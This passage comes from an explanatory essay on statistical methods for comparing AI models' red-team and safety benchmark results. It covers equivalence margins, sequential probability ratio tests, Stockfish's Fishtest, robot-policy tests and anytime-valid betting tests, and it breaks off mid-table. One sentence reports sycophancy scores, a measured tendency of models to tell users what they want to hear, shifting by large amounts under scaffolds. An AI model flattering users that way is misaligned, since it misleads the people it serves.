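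Drug regulators rely heavily on equivalence trials. *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* cites an extrapolation from US Food and Drug Administration data suggesting that as many as 78% of drugs approved in 2008 reached the market on the basis of such trials.

*Three-sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) extends the method to cover a win for either side. It divides the possible true differences into three ranges that don't overlap. For each range, the evaluator tests the claim that the true difference lies in it, using a 5% significance level. The evaluator gives a verdict only if two of the three claims are rejected. Exactly one claim is true, and only rejecting that one is an error, so the three tests together have an error rate of at most 5%. The results for the red-team example are below.

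| Claim about the true difference | p-value | Rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| B is worse by more than 2 points | 0.0005 | Yes |
| The models are within 2 points of each other | 0.67 | No |
| A is worse by more than 2 points | 0.67 | No |

Two claims remain, so the comparison ends with no decision. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* how to get the same answer from two confidence intervals. If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond the margin, the difference is large enough to matter. If the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin on both sides, the models are practically equivalent. Any other result is inconclusive. Here, the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 5.3 points and the 90% interval from about 0.3 to 4.9, so both contain the margin of 2 points.

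This test could hardly have shown equivalence, whatever the result. With 500 prompts and disagreement on about one in ten, the 90% interval extends 2.3 points to each side of the estimate, which makes it too wide to fit in an equivalence zone that extends only 2 points. The interval starts to fit at about 660 shared prompts, which is also Bechhofer's number for the paired design. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence between two equal models, the red team would need about 2,100 prompts. An evaluator can work this out before running the test, and should tell readers if one of the three verdicts was never possible.

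A margin also changes which models are hardest to separate, from nearly equal ones in a test against zero to ones whose true difference is close to the margin in a three-sided test. If the true difference equals the 2-point margin, at least 92% of comparisons end with no decision, however many prompts the red team uses. For an 80% chance of showing that the difference exceeds the margin, the red team needs about 7,600 shared prompts if the true difference is 3 points and about 1,900 if it is 4 points.

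A difference can be statistically significant and still inconclusive. In one of Isager and Fitzgerald's examples, a company tests a sales tactic and treats any change below $10,000 a month as negligible. The measured effect is a loss of $15,500 with a standard error of $3,000. That is more than five standard errors from zero, but the result is inconclusive because the true loss could plausibly be a little under $10,000.

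A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 60,112 scored evaluations to test whether scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, change the model's results on safety benchmarks. Averaged over six models, two of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points each. Both effects were statistically significant but practically equivalent to zero under the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance. The third scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), clearly beyond the margin.

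Evaluators can use both kinds of test. Isager and Fitzgerald show how to add a test against zero without raising the error rate, and suggest doing so when the margin might change later. With a larger sample, the red team might then be able to report that B is safer but that it isn't yet clear whether the difference matters. That seems more useful than reporting either finding alone.

### The region of practical equivalence

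Bayesians call the range inside the margin the region of practical equivalence. The analyst calculates a probability distribution for the true difference and, under a common rule, finds the interval that contains 95% of the probability. The analyst then declares the models equivalent if that interval is entirely inside the region, declares a difference if it is entirely outside, and otherwise makes no decision.

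In the red-team example, a prior that treats all differences as equally likely gives a 67% probability that A is worse by more than 2 points and a 33% probability that the models are practically equivalent. With the prior based on past comparisons (centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points), the probability of equivalence rises to 76%. Neither analysis supports a verdict at 95%, but the more probable conclusion depends on the prior, so a report that uses this method has to state its prior.

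Some analysts prefer the Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under two competing claims. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019) applies it to all three kinds of trial. The Bayes factor can favour one claim while the final probability favours the other. With the second prior above, the probability of equivalence fell from 85% before the test to 76% afterwards. The data are therefore about 1.8 times as probable if the models are not equivalent, even though equivalence remains more probable overall.

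### When "not much worse" is enough

Non-inferiority is the finding that one model isn't worse than another by more than the margin. It suits cases where the new model has some other advantage. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI models that make decisions, credits a method with an "efficiency gain" if its outcome is non-inferior and it uses less of at least one resource, such as human reviews or computing time.

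Non-inferiority depends on only one end of the interval. In the red-team example, the 90% interval puts B's advantage at no less than 0.3 points, so B is non-inferior to A. The same data don't show that A is non-inferior to B, because A could be worse by as much as 4.9 points. A developer can therefore learn that replacing A with B is acceptable even when the comparison ends with no decision. If the two models are equal and the margin is 2 points, an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority requires about 1,500 shared prompts, compared with 2,100 for equivalence.

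Some guides are stricter about the error rate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the 95% interval for both findings, so each one-sided test has a 2.5% error rate. B also passes this stricter test, since the lower end of its 95% interval is −0.1. Goeman and colleagues use the full 5% on one side, which gives their method more power to establish non-inferiority than the usual two-sided approach.

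Non-inferiority tests can miss a gradual decline when developers compare each release only with the one before. If each version only has to be less than 2 points worse than its predecessor, scores could fall by almost 10 points over five releases without any release failing the test. Comparing every release with the same fixed version prevents this.

### Setting the margin from the harm

All of this depends on the margin, which is the part that statistics can't supply. A buyer can start from the extra harm they would tolerate and divide it by the number of attempts they expect:

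$$\delta = \frac{\text{tolerable extra successes}}{\text{expected attempts}}.$$

Suppose a company expects 50,000 attacks a month on its service and has the staff to handle 200 more successful ones than it does now. Its margin is 200/50,000, or 0.4 percentage points. A 2-point margin would allow 1,000 more. But if only a tenth of real attacks are as strong as the red team's prompts and the rest always fail, the margin on the red team's test rises to 4 points. Converting between the test and real use is usually the weakest step and deserves more attention than the choice of significance test.

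The sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so Bechhofer's requirement of 1,218 prompts per model rises to about 30,400 at a margin of 0.4 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* defends its 2-point margin partly as the smallest that its paired comparisons can detect, though it also advises anyone for whom wrong actions have serious consequences to use a smaller one. An evaluator with too few prompts for the margin that the potential harm justifies should expect no decision rather than widen the margin, which would only hide the shortage.

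Conventional values are not much better. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a margin tied to something concrete, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, over a round number. Isager and Fitzgerald advise against standard benchmarks for small and large effects, and suggest literature on eliciting a margin from experts and the people affected.

A margin in percentage points can be far too wide when failures are rare. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests whether speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check, affects safety. With a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed the equivalence test. The other two were on general-knowledge and science questions, where both versions had identical scores at the top of the scale and the simple interval formula did not work.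 But in the part of the study with the strictest checking, only 0.35% of responses changed their safety label, so a 3-point margin would have allowed a much larger change. For an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a 2-point margin would treat a twentyfold increase as negligible. A limit on the ratio of the two rates makes more sense there.

A margin on the average over models can also miss large changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On Gringras's benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the most harmful scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Averaging over categories of harm could hide changes in the same way, so a serious category needs its own margin.

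Evaluators should also fix the margin before they see the results, because anyone who knows the interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of language models, discloses that a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were in. All five intervals fell inside it, and the paper labels the finding exploratory.

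In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) think the whole approach is mistaken, because analysts can rarely justify any particular margin. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, already does this. In the red-team example, the smallest margin is 2.6 + 1.645 × 1.4, or about 4.9 points, which a buyer can compare with their own tolerance.

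Critics object that such a margin passes its own test by construction. According to Koobs and Koning, Ng argued in 2003 that an identical repeat of the experiment would confirm the margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the margin is still a valid upper bound on the true difference, and that a bound is useful for more decisions than a pass or fail at a single margin. The analyst must fix the confidence level in advance, although Koobs and Koning also develop a version that lets the analyst choose it afterwards.

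The right choice depends on who will use the result. A developer who publishes one comparison for thousands of customers can't know every customer's margin, so the bound of 4.9 points is more useful to publish. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new version needs a margin fixed beforehand. Otherwise, a developer with a small, noisy test could call two models "equivalent to within 5 points" without showing that a 5-point difference is too small to matter.

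## How does a sequential test decide when to stop?

In every design so far, the evaluator chooses the number of prompts before the test begins. If one model is far worse than the other, most of those prompts are unnecessary. A sequential test checks after each result whether the evidence is strong enough, and stops as soon as it is. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in the 1940s. On its own, the SPRT never returns "no decision", so an evaluator who wants that outcome has to add it.

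### Wald's test on discordant pairs

The SPRT compares two specific hypotheses, which in the red-team example come from the 2-point margin. The models disagree on about one prompt in ten, so a true gap of 2 points means that the discordant pairs split 60:40. One hypothesis is that A fails in 60% of discordant pairs, and the other is that A fails in 40% of them.

Only discordant pairs affect the test, because the other results are equally probable under both hypotheses. If only A fails, the result is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. If only B fails, the ratio is 0.4/0.6. The ratios of successive prompts multiply, so their logarithms add. After a failures by A alone and b by B alone, the likelihood ratio Λ satisfies

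$$\log \Lambda = a \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + b \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 0.405\,(a - b).$$

The evaluator therefore only has to keep track of the lead, a − b.

To find the boundary, suppose the evaluator declares A worse once Λ reaches some value U. Every sequence of results that ends this way is at least U times as probable at 60% as at 40%, so the total chance of this verdict is too. The evaluator wants that chance to be 95% in the first case, where the verdict is right, and 5% in the second, where it is wrong. This gives U = 0.95/0.05 = 19. By symmetry, the boundary for declaring B worse is 1/19, and the logarithms of the two boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, source code for testing game-playing programs, uses the general formulas, log((1 − β)/α) and log(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are the two error rates.

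Each discordant pair moves the total by 0.405, so reaching 2.94 takes a lead of 2.94/0.405, or about 7.3. The lead has to be a whole number, so testing stops when one model has failed alone 8 more times than the other. Rounding up makes the test slightly stricter than planned. At a true split of 60:40, the probability of choosing the wrong model is 1/(1 + 1.5⁸), or 3.8%.

### How long the test runs

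If one model wins 60% of discordant pairs, its lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per pair on average. Its final lead is +8 in 96.2% of tests and −8 in the rest, an average of 7.4, so the test takes an average of 7.4/0.2 = 37 discordant pairs. If the models are even, the average lead stays at zero, but the square of the lead grows by 1 per pair on average. The test ends when the square reaches 8² = 64, so it takes an average of 64 discordant pairs.

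Bechhofer's fixed-sample procedure needs about 660 prompts, which yield about 65 discordant pairs, for the same margin and error rate. The SPRT needs about 380 on average. The gap and the error rate in the table apply only if A is the worse model.

| True split | True gap (points) | Average discordant pairs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 64 | neither model is better |
| 55:45 | 1.0 | 53 | 17% |
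| 60:40 | 2.0 | 37 | 3.8% |
| 70:30 | 3.9 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 80:20 | 5.9 | 13 | under 0.01% |

Smaller margins require much longer tests. With a 1-point margin, the hypotheses become 55% and 45%, each pair provides half as much evidence, and the required lead rises from 8 to 15. The test then takes an average of 136 discordant pairs when the true split is 55:45 and 225 when the models are evenly matched.

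The red team's 49 discordant pairs split 31 to 18. If they had arrived in random order, the SPRT with the 2-point margin would have stopped after about 25 pairs on average and almost certainly declared B safer. The two-sided tests returned no decision even after using all 49 pairs. The SPRT stops sooner partly because, like Bechhofer's procedure, it limits errors only when the true gap is at least 2 points.

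### Why the plain SPRT always ends in a verdict

Until the test stops, the lead is between −7 and 7. Fifteen lone failures in a row by the same model would carry it past a boundary from anywhere in that range. Such a run is certain to happen if testing continues long enough, though a less lopsided sequence usually ends the test first. When the models are evenly matched, 18% of tests are still running after 100 discordant pairs and only 2.6% after 200. Every test between them eventually declares one model worse, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

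The SPRT runs longest when the truth lies between its two hypotheses, because evidence for one keeps cancelling out evidence for the other. This is awkward for safety comparisons because the test uses the most prompts on pairs of models whose difference matters least, and then gives a verdict that is little better than chance.

### Stopping at a cap

The simplest remedy is to fix a maximum number of trials, or cap, in advance. If the lead hasn't reached 8 in either direction by then, the evaluator returns no decision. The table shows how the choice of cap affects the example.

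| Cap (discordant pairs) | No decision at 50:50 | No decision at 60:40 | Wrong verdict at 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | 32% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 39% | 14% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 3% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Capping the test at 60 discordant pairs, or about 610 prompts, leaves about 40% of comparisons between evenly matched models undecided. The cap also reduces the average length of comparisons between such models from 64 discordant pairs to 43.

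A cap can only remove verdicts, so it lowers the share of all comparisons that end in a wrong verdict. It doesn't lower the share of verdicts that are wrong, which for every cap in the table is 3.8% at a true split of 60:40 and 17% at 55:45.

The evaluator has to accept a no-decision result. Naming whichever model is ahead at the cap of 60, and tossing a coin for ties, would raise the wrong-direction error at 60:40 from 3.2% to about 6.8%, above the 5% the test was designed for.

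A cap is also weak protection against false winners. With a cap of 60, 61% of comparisons between equally good models end with one of them declared worse. To bring that below 5%, the evaluator would have to require a lead of 18 instead of 8, but then about 70% of comparisons would end with no decision even when the true split is 60:40. An evaluator who wants to avoid both false winners and missed differences needs a higher cap.

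### Sobel and Wald's three hypotheses

In 1949, Milton Sobel and Wald introduced a test that chooses between three hypotheses instead of two by running two SPRTs on the same data. For example, the hypotheses could be that model A fails in 40%, 50% or 60% of discordant pairs. One SPRT compares 40% with 50%, the other compares 50% with 60%, and testing continues until both have stopped.

| SPRT of 50% against 60% | SPRT of 40% against 50% | Verdict |
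|---|---|---|
| Chooses 60% | Chooses 50% | A is worse |
| Chooses 50% | Chooses 50% | The models are practically equivalent |
| Chooses 50% | Chooses 40% | B is worse |

The remaining combination, 60% from one test and 40% from the other, is contradictory, but it can't occur if both tests use the same boundaries. A lead large enough for one test to choose 60% will already have made the other choose 50%.

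With the extra verdict, each SPRT has to separate hypotheses that are half as far apart, which takes roughly four times as much data. With boundaries of ±2.94, the average length at 60:40 is about 130 discordant pairs, compared with 37 for the two-hypothesis test. For evenly matched models it is roughly 190 pairs, or about 1,900 prompts, and the test declares them equivalent about 90% of the time. A fixed-sample equivalence test would need about 2,650 prompts for the same chance of declaring equivalence. The test is again slowest when the true split lies between hypotheses. At 55:45, it averages over 210 pairs and declares the models equivalent about as often as it declares A worse.

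With boundaries of ±2.94, each SPRT has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting equality, so up to about 10% of comparisons between equally good models can end with a false winner. An evaluator who wants 5% in total has to set stricter boundaries for rejecting equality.

Like the plain SPRT, Sobel and Wald's test doesn't abstain, because "practically equivalent" is a verdict. But when two models are nearly even, it can report equivalence, which is more useful than naming an arbitrary winner. Adding a cap allows four outcomes: a win for the first model, a win for the second, equivalence, and no decision. This capped version seems the best of the designs here for most safety comparisons, provided the evaluator can run enough prompts for equivalence to be a realistic result.

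### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that when either hypothesis is true, no test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average than the plain SPRT (reviewed in Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). The theorem doesn't cover cases where the truth lies between the hypotheses, such as when the models are evenly matched. With 5% error rates, the SPRT then averages 64 pairs, barely below the fixed-sample test's 65. With 1% error rates, the required lead is 12 and the SPRT averages 144 pairs, while a fixed-sample test needs only about 130.

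The Kiefer-Weiss problem, which Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss studied in 1957, is to find the test with the smallest worst-case average length among all tests that keep the two error rates below chosen limits. The worst case is taken over every possible true value, including those between the hypotheses. An evaluator who expects most pairs of models to be nearly even should care more about this worst case than about the SPRT's optimality.

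The solution has boundaries that narrow as data accumulate. For 1% errors in the example, an approximate solution requires a lead of about 19 at the start and one less for every ten discordant pairs. By a rough calculation, it takes about 100 pairs on average instead of 144 when the models are even, and about 65 instead of 59 at 60:40. Testing can't go on past about 190 pairs, because by then any lead is enough.

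That also means a Kiefer–Weiss test always names a winner. It shortens comparisons between similar models but doesn't make the verdicts more meaningful. To allow a test to return no decision, an evaluator still needs either a cap on the sample size that takes effect before the boundaries meet or a third hypothesis.

### Chess engines

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, have used the SPRT on a large scale. Volunteers lend computer time to Fishtest, a public system that plays a modified version of the engine against the current one. For the release of Stockfish 15 in 2022, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, according to Stockfish's *Releases* (2026). Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion games in the preceding year.

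Fishtest's hypotheses are in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 2-point lead means an expected score of about 50.3%. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual pairs of hypotheses. Developers first test a new idea in short games, comparing a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2. If it passes, they test it in longer games with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5. Developers who only want to simplify the code use −1.75 and 0.25, which amounts to a non-inferiority test. In a Fishtest result quoted by Pohl (2024), in *SPCC*, both error rates are 5% and the log boundaries are −2.94 and 2.94, as in the worked example.

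The second stage matters because most ideas don't work. If all 13,000 changes had been new ideas with no effect, each tested once, about 650 would have passed the first stage by luck. The chance of passing both stages is below 0.25%, so at most about 33 would have passed both. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* also limits each idea to four or five tries, to reduce the chance that it passes by luck.

About half of the games between such similar engines are draws. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system scores games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. Two draws count as the same middle result as a win and a loss. The engines swap colours between the two games, so much of the advantage an opening gives one side cancels out, as the difficulty of a prompt does in a paired comparison. In one test from February 2026, the variance of a pair's score was 0.137,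 compared with 0.262 if the two games were treated as independent, so the paired analysis needed only about half as many games.

The probabilities of the five results are unknown in advance, so Fishtest uses a generalised SPRT, which replaces them with the values that best fit the data under each hypothesis. It also sets the bounds in normalised Elo, which divides the expected advantage by the variability of the scores. As a result, the expected length of a test depends only on the chosen bounds and not on how often the engines draw.

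With bounds of 0 and 2, testing a change with no effect takes about 160,000 games on average, and testing a change worth 1 point takes about 260,000. Published tests are of roughly this length, though some are much shorter. The table combines results from Stockfish's release notes and Pohl's post with two from Next Chess Move, a website that lists the tests behind each development version (*Dev Builds » 20260228-1058*, 2026; *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309*, 2026).

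| Change | Games | Hypotheses (points) | Number of games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster evaluation, 2024 | Long | 0.5 and 2.5 | 12,936 | Pass |
| Search change, February 2026 | Short | 0 and 2 | 89,472 | Pass |
| Same search change | Long | 0.5 and 2.5 | 95,880 | Pass |
| New neural network, February 2026 | Short | 0 and 2 | 189,184 | Fail |
| Same neural network | Long | 0.5 and 2.5 | 37,902 | Pass |
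| Mate-finding change, August 2026 | Short | −1.75 and 0.25 | 203,424 | Pass |

Pohl calls the first of these very rare. The table also leans towards successes, because the sources mostly list changes that the developers adopted.

In its failed test, the new network won 49,649 games and lost 49,635. A two-sided test against zero would have returned no decision, but the SPRT could only end by accepting 0 or 2 points, and it accepted 0. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* lists three possible results, "pass, fail, or yellow". In the related system OpenBench, according to the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, yellow means that the test failed but the new version won at least as many games as it lost, so it still counts as a decision. The label can suggest what to try next, since Stockfish lets developers combine two small changes that narrowly failed and test the combination.

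Without a cap, a test can run for a very long time. The forum thread *SPRT questions* quotes a Stockfish test with older bounds of 0 and 4.5 that was still undecided after 233,707 games. The measured gain was about 2.3 on the same scale, almost exactly midway between the hypotheses. A test also takes longer than necessary to detect a large difference when its hypotheses are close together. In *sprt and margin of error*, Ajedrecista and Linscott advise wider bounds for such cases. Linscott, Fishtest's author, explains that its settings are meant for small improvements, not gains of 60 or 70 points.

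Early stopping also exaggerates the size of a difference. Stockfish's FAQ warns that rating estimates for changes that pass are biased, and that the gain measured for a whole series of changes is typically smaller than the sum of the individual estimates. In the worked example, a test that stops at the 20th discordant pair must have a split of 14 to 6, or 70%, even if the true split is 60:40. An evaluator who reports a sequential verdict shouldn't present the observed gap as if it came from a fixed sample.

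A verdict also holds only for the conditions of the test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) describes tuned parameters that passed two tests in very long games, after 21,424 and 33,410 games, then failed a non-regression test in short games after 17,504. The nearest equivalent for language models would be a version that resists single attacks better but does worse over long conversations.

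### Robot policies that may stay unranked

Someone has to reset the scene after every robot trial, so researchers can't run 200,000 trials as they can with chess engines. They often compare two robot policies (the programs that control the robot's movements) on 10 to 60 trials each. Snyder and colleagues designed a test for this situation, called STEP, that can end in "Fail To Decide".

The evaluator first chooses an error rate and a cap on the number of rounds. In each round, both policies attempt the task once. A precomputed table then gives the next action for every possible combination of the two policies' success counts and the number of rounds so far: declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or continue. If the test reaches the cap without declaring either policy better, it returns no decision.

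Snyder and colleagues build the table from the cases where a false winner is most likely, which are those where both policies have the same true success rate. For each rate on a grid from 0 to 1, they calculate the probability of each combination of successes. They divide the allowed error evenly over the rounds, so a 5% error rate with a cap of 50 rounds allows 0.1 percentage points per round. For each round in turn, an optimiser then makes the stopping region as large as possible without exceeding the error allowed so far at any rate on the grid. Because the calculation uses exact probabilities, it works for small samples and for success rates near zero.

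STEP needed few trials when the difference between policies was large. On a towel-folding task, the two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and with a cap of 50, STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. Raising the cap to 500 increased this only to 23, so a high cap adds few trials when the difference is large.

Two comparisons of robots putting a carrot on a plate ended undecided after 100 real-world trials per condition. The first tested a policy called Octo, which succeeded in 68% of trials, and in 59% when distracting objects were more common. The second compared Octo's 68% with 76% for another policy, OpenVLA. The other two practical methods that Snyder and colleagues tried were also undecided. If the measured rates were the true ones, the cap would have to be about 500 trials to reach a verdict reliably.

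The reported saving of up to 32% is relative to another sequential test, not a fixed sample. It corresponds to a comparison of two versions of Octo on three simulated tasks, with an error rate of 1% for each.

| Task | Success rates after 500 trials | STEP | Lai's method | Anytime-valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put spoon on towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Put eggplant in basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 | 125 | 192 |
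| Stack cubes | 0% and 3.0% | 225 | 417 | 329 |
| Total trials per policy | | 392 | 578 | 554 |

Lai's method relies on a normal approximation, and the anytime-valid method needs no cap. STEP used 74% fewer trials than a fixed plan of 1,500 per policy. It was faster than Lai's method on only one of the three tasks, stacking cubes, where one policy never succeeded and the other rarely did. Safety tests with attack success rates near zero resemble that task, so an exact method is probably worth the trouble for them. An SPRT designed with the measured success rates would have needed 289 trials, but no real evaluator could match that because the rates aren't known in advance.

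STEP uses only each policy's total number of successes, so it ignores which trials the policies had in common. For two language models that answer the same prompts, this would lose the benefit of pairing, so a capped SPRT on discordant pairs is probably better.

### Scores beyond success and failure

A robot that completes 90% of a task gets the same score as one that never moves if the only possible results are success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential comparison to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1 and changes after each round:

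$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl(1 + \xi_n (r_1 - r_0)\bigr).$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξₙ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test chooses from earlier results. If the new policy isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, whichever ξₙ the test chooses. This makes X an e-process, so the limit on the error rate holds however often the evaluator checks X. With a limit of 5%, the test declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

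Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing data on ten tasks, five in simulation with 200 trials per policy and five on real robots with 50 trials per policy. The trial counts below include both policies. If the test reached no decision on a task, all of that task's trials are counted.

| Test and score | Simulated trials used (of 2,000) | Real trials used (of 500) | Tasks with no decision (of 10) |
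|---|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 | 4 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 | 2 |

Partial credit reduced the number of simulated trials by 70% compared with the fixed plan and by 53% compared with STEP. The saving comes from the richer score rather than a better test, since on artificial success-or-failure data STEP needed 95 trials on average and N-SCORE needed about 118.

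The two rows also measure different things. On an apple-cutting task, the comparison using partial credit reached a verdict after 29 trials per policy, while the one using success rates was still undecided after 50. The partial-credit verdict means that one policy gets further through the task on average, but not necessarily that it finishes more often. A red team could similarly grade how much useful detail a harmful answer contains instead of only whether the attack succeeded. It would probably need fewer prompts to reach verdicts, but a model that often leaks a little information could then score worse than one that occasionally gives complete instructions. The evaluator has to decide which of these failures matters more before choosing the score.

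## Can results be checked as they arrive without raising the error rate?

Red-team results usually arrive in batches. Running an ordinary significance test after each batch and stopping as soon as one model looks worse raises the error rate, because each extra test adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a real difference. The SPRT avoids this problem because Wald set its boundaries for a check after every result. An evaluator who wants to test against a difference of zero, or who may have to stop at an unplanned moment, needs another method.

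### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often repeated testing produces a false winner when there is no true difference. They assumed that the investigator tests at the 5% level after every new observation and stops at the first significant result. The table shows these rates. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the figures for measurements that follow a bell curve, and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives those for coin tosses.

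| Number of looks | False winners, bell curve | False winners, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |

The coin-toss column applies to discordant pairs tested one at a time. Its first entry can be checked by hand. The earliest possible significant result is one model failing alone in all of the first six pairs, which has a probability of 2/64, or 3.1%. The next opportunity comes after nine pairs, with a split of 8 to 1. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine, 12 reach that split without starting with six in a row, which adds 2.3% and brings the total to 5.5%. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), on the blog Statistics in Seattle, reports simulations of the longer sequences that also gave 23% for 100 tosses.

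The red team in the example collected 49 discordant pairs. If it had tested after each one, it would have had about a 17% chance of naming a winner between two equally safe models. Testing after each of five large batches gives about a 14% chance, and testing only twice still gives 8%. With no limit on the number of tests, the chance approaches 100%.

### Planning the looks

A group-sequential test fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each. McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks at the 5% level produce a false winner almost 20% of the time, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings this back to 5%. According to Gluud and Thorlund's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (2025), McPherson also wanted the number and timing of the looks written into a trial's protocol.

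The two best-known designs differ in how they divide the 5% between looks. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) lists the p-value needed to stop at each of five looks.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
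| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.2% |

Skovlund applied three-look versions of Pocock's design and O'Brien and Fleming's design to a trial of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, which had actually run for ten years with a single analysis. At the first look, after four years, the p-value was 1.1%. The trial would have stopped there under Pocock's threshold of 2.2%, but continued to the second look at seven years under O'Brien and Fleming's threshold of 0.06%.

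Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a decision at the final look. If a five-look comparison finishes with a p-value of 3%, it ends in a decision under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not under Pocock's. Skovlund found that power drops from 80% to 72% if the investigator keeps the sample size of a fixed test, and that restoring it requires a maximum sample about 20% larger. For the red team's gap of 2.6 points, the maximum would rise from 1,130 prompts to about 1,360. By a rough calculation, the average would fall to about 900 if the gap is real, because many comparisons would stop early. If the models are equal, nearly all comparisons would run to the maximum.

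The looks don't have to be evenly spaced. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes spending functions, which set how much of the 5% the evaluator can use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. But these designs normally require the test statistics to follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when an early look includes only a handful of discordant pairs.

### Savings on a leaderboard of vision-language models

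*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies a Pocock design to existing results for 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The benchmark has about 14,400 questions from six datasets. Each evaluation starts with 600 questions and adds 100 at a time until a stopping rule applies. For comparing two models, the main rules are efficacy (the difference is significant), practical equivalence and futility (a meaningful difference has become unlikely).

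The paper's best-known figure, an 80% saving, is for estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points, which is easier than comparing two models. Arviv and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models for a significant difference at 95% confidence. The test usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the gap was above 2 points, but typically used the whole benchmark when it was below 1.2 points. It found no significant difference for about 24% of all pairs. A 2-point equivalence margin let the test stop early on pairs with a gap close to zero.

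A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated only 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential test. This gap is weak evidence about which test is better, because the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many questions on a close pair. Arviv and colleagues note that their fixed-sample method is more powerful per question. The sequential test's strength is that it uses more questions on the pairs that need them. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs, so a leaderboard built this way would contain more false winners than a reader would expect from the 5% error rate.

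In a test closer to a release decision, the evaluators checked whether a new model beat the old one by at least 2 points, and also stopped when that became unlikely. They used 63% of the questions on average.

Arviv and colleagues write that a user can stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees. A Pocock design keeps them if the user stops early without a verdict, since that can't create a false winner, but not if the user continues past the last planned look because the result was disappointing.

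### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Anytime-valid tests let an evaluator check results as they arrive without raising the error rate. They measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets against the claim the evaluator hopes to reject.

Suppose the claim is that A is no worse than B. Before each discordant pair, the bettor stakes a fraction λ of their wealth, at even odds, on A being the model that fails. With λ = 0.2, the wealth W changes as follows:

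$$W_n = \begin{cases} 1.2\,W_{n-1} & \text{if only A fails} \\ 0.8\,W_{n-1} & \text{if only B fails.} \end{cases}$$

If the models are equally likely to fail, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If A is actually safer, the average is below 1. This makes the wealth an e-process, like the running measure in N-SCORE. A second bettor stakes the same fraction on B. If the first five discordant pairs go against A, A, B, A and A, their wealth develops like this:

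| Discordant pair | Model that failed | Wealth of bettor on A | Wealth of bettor on B |
|---|---|---|---|
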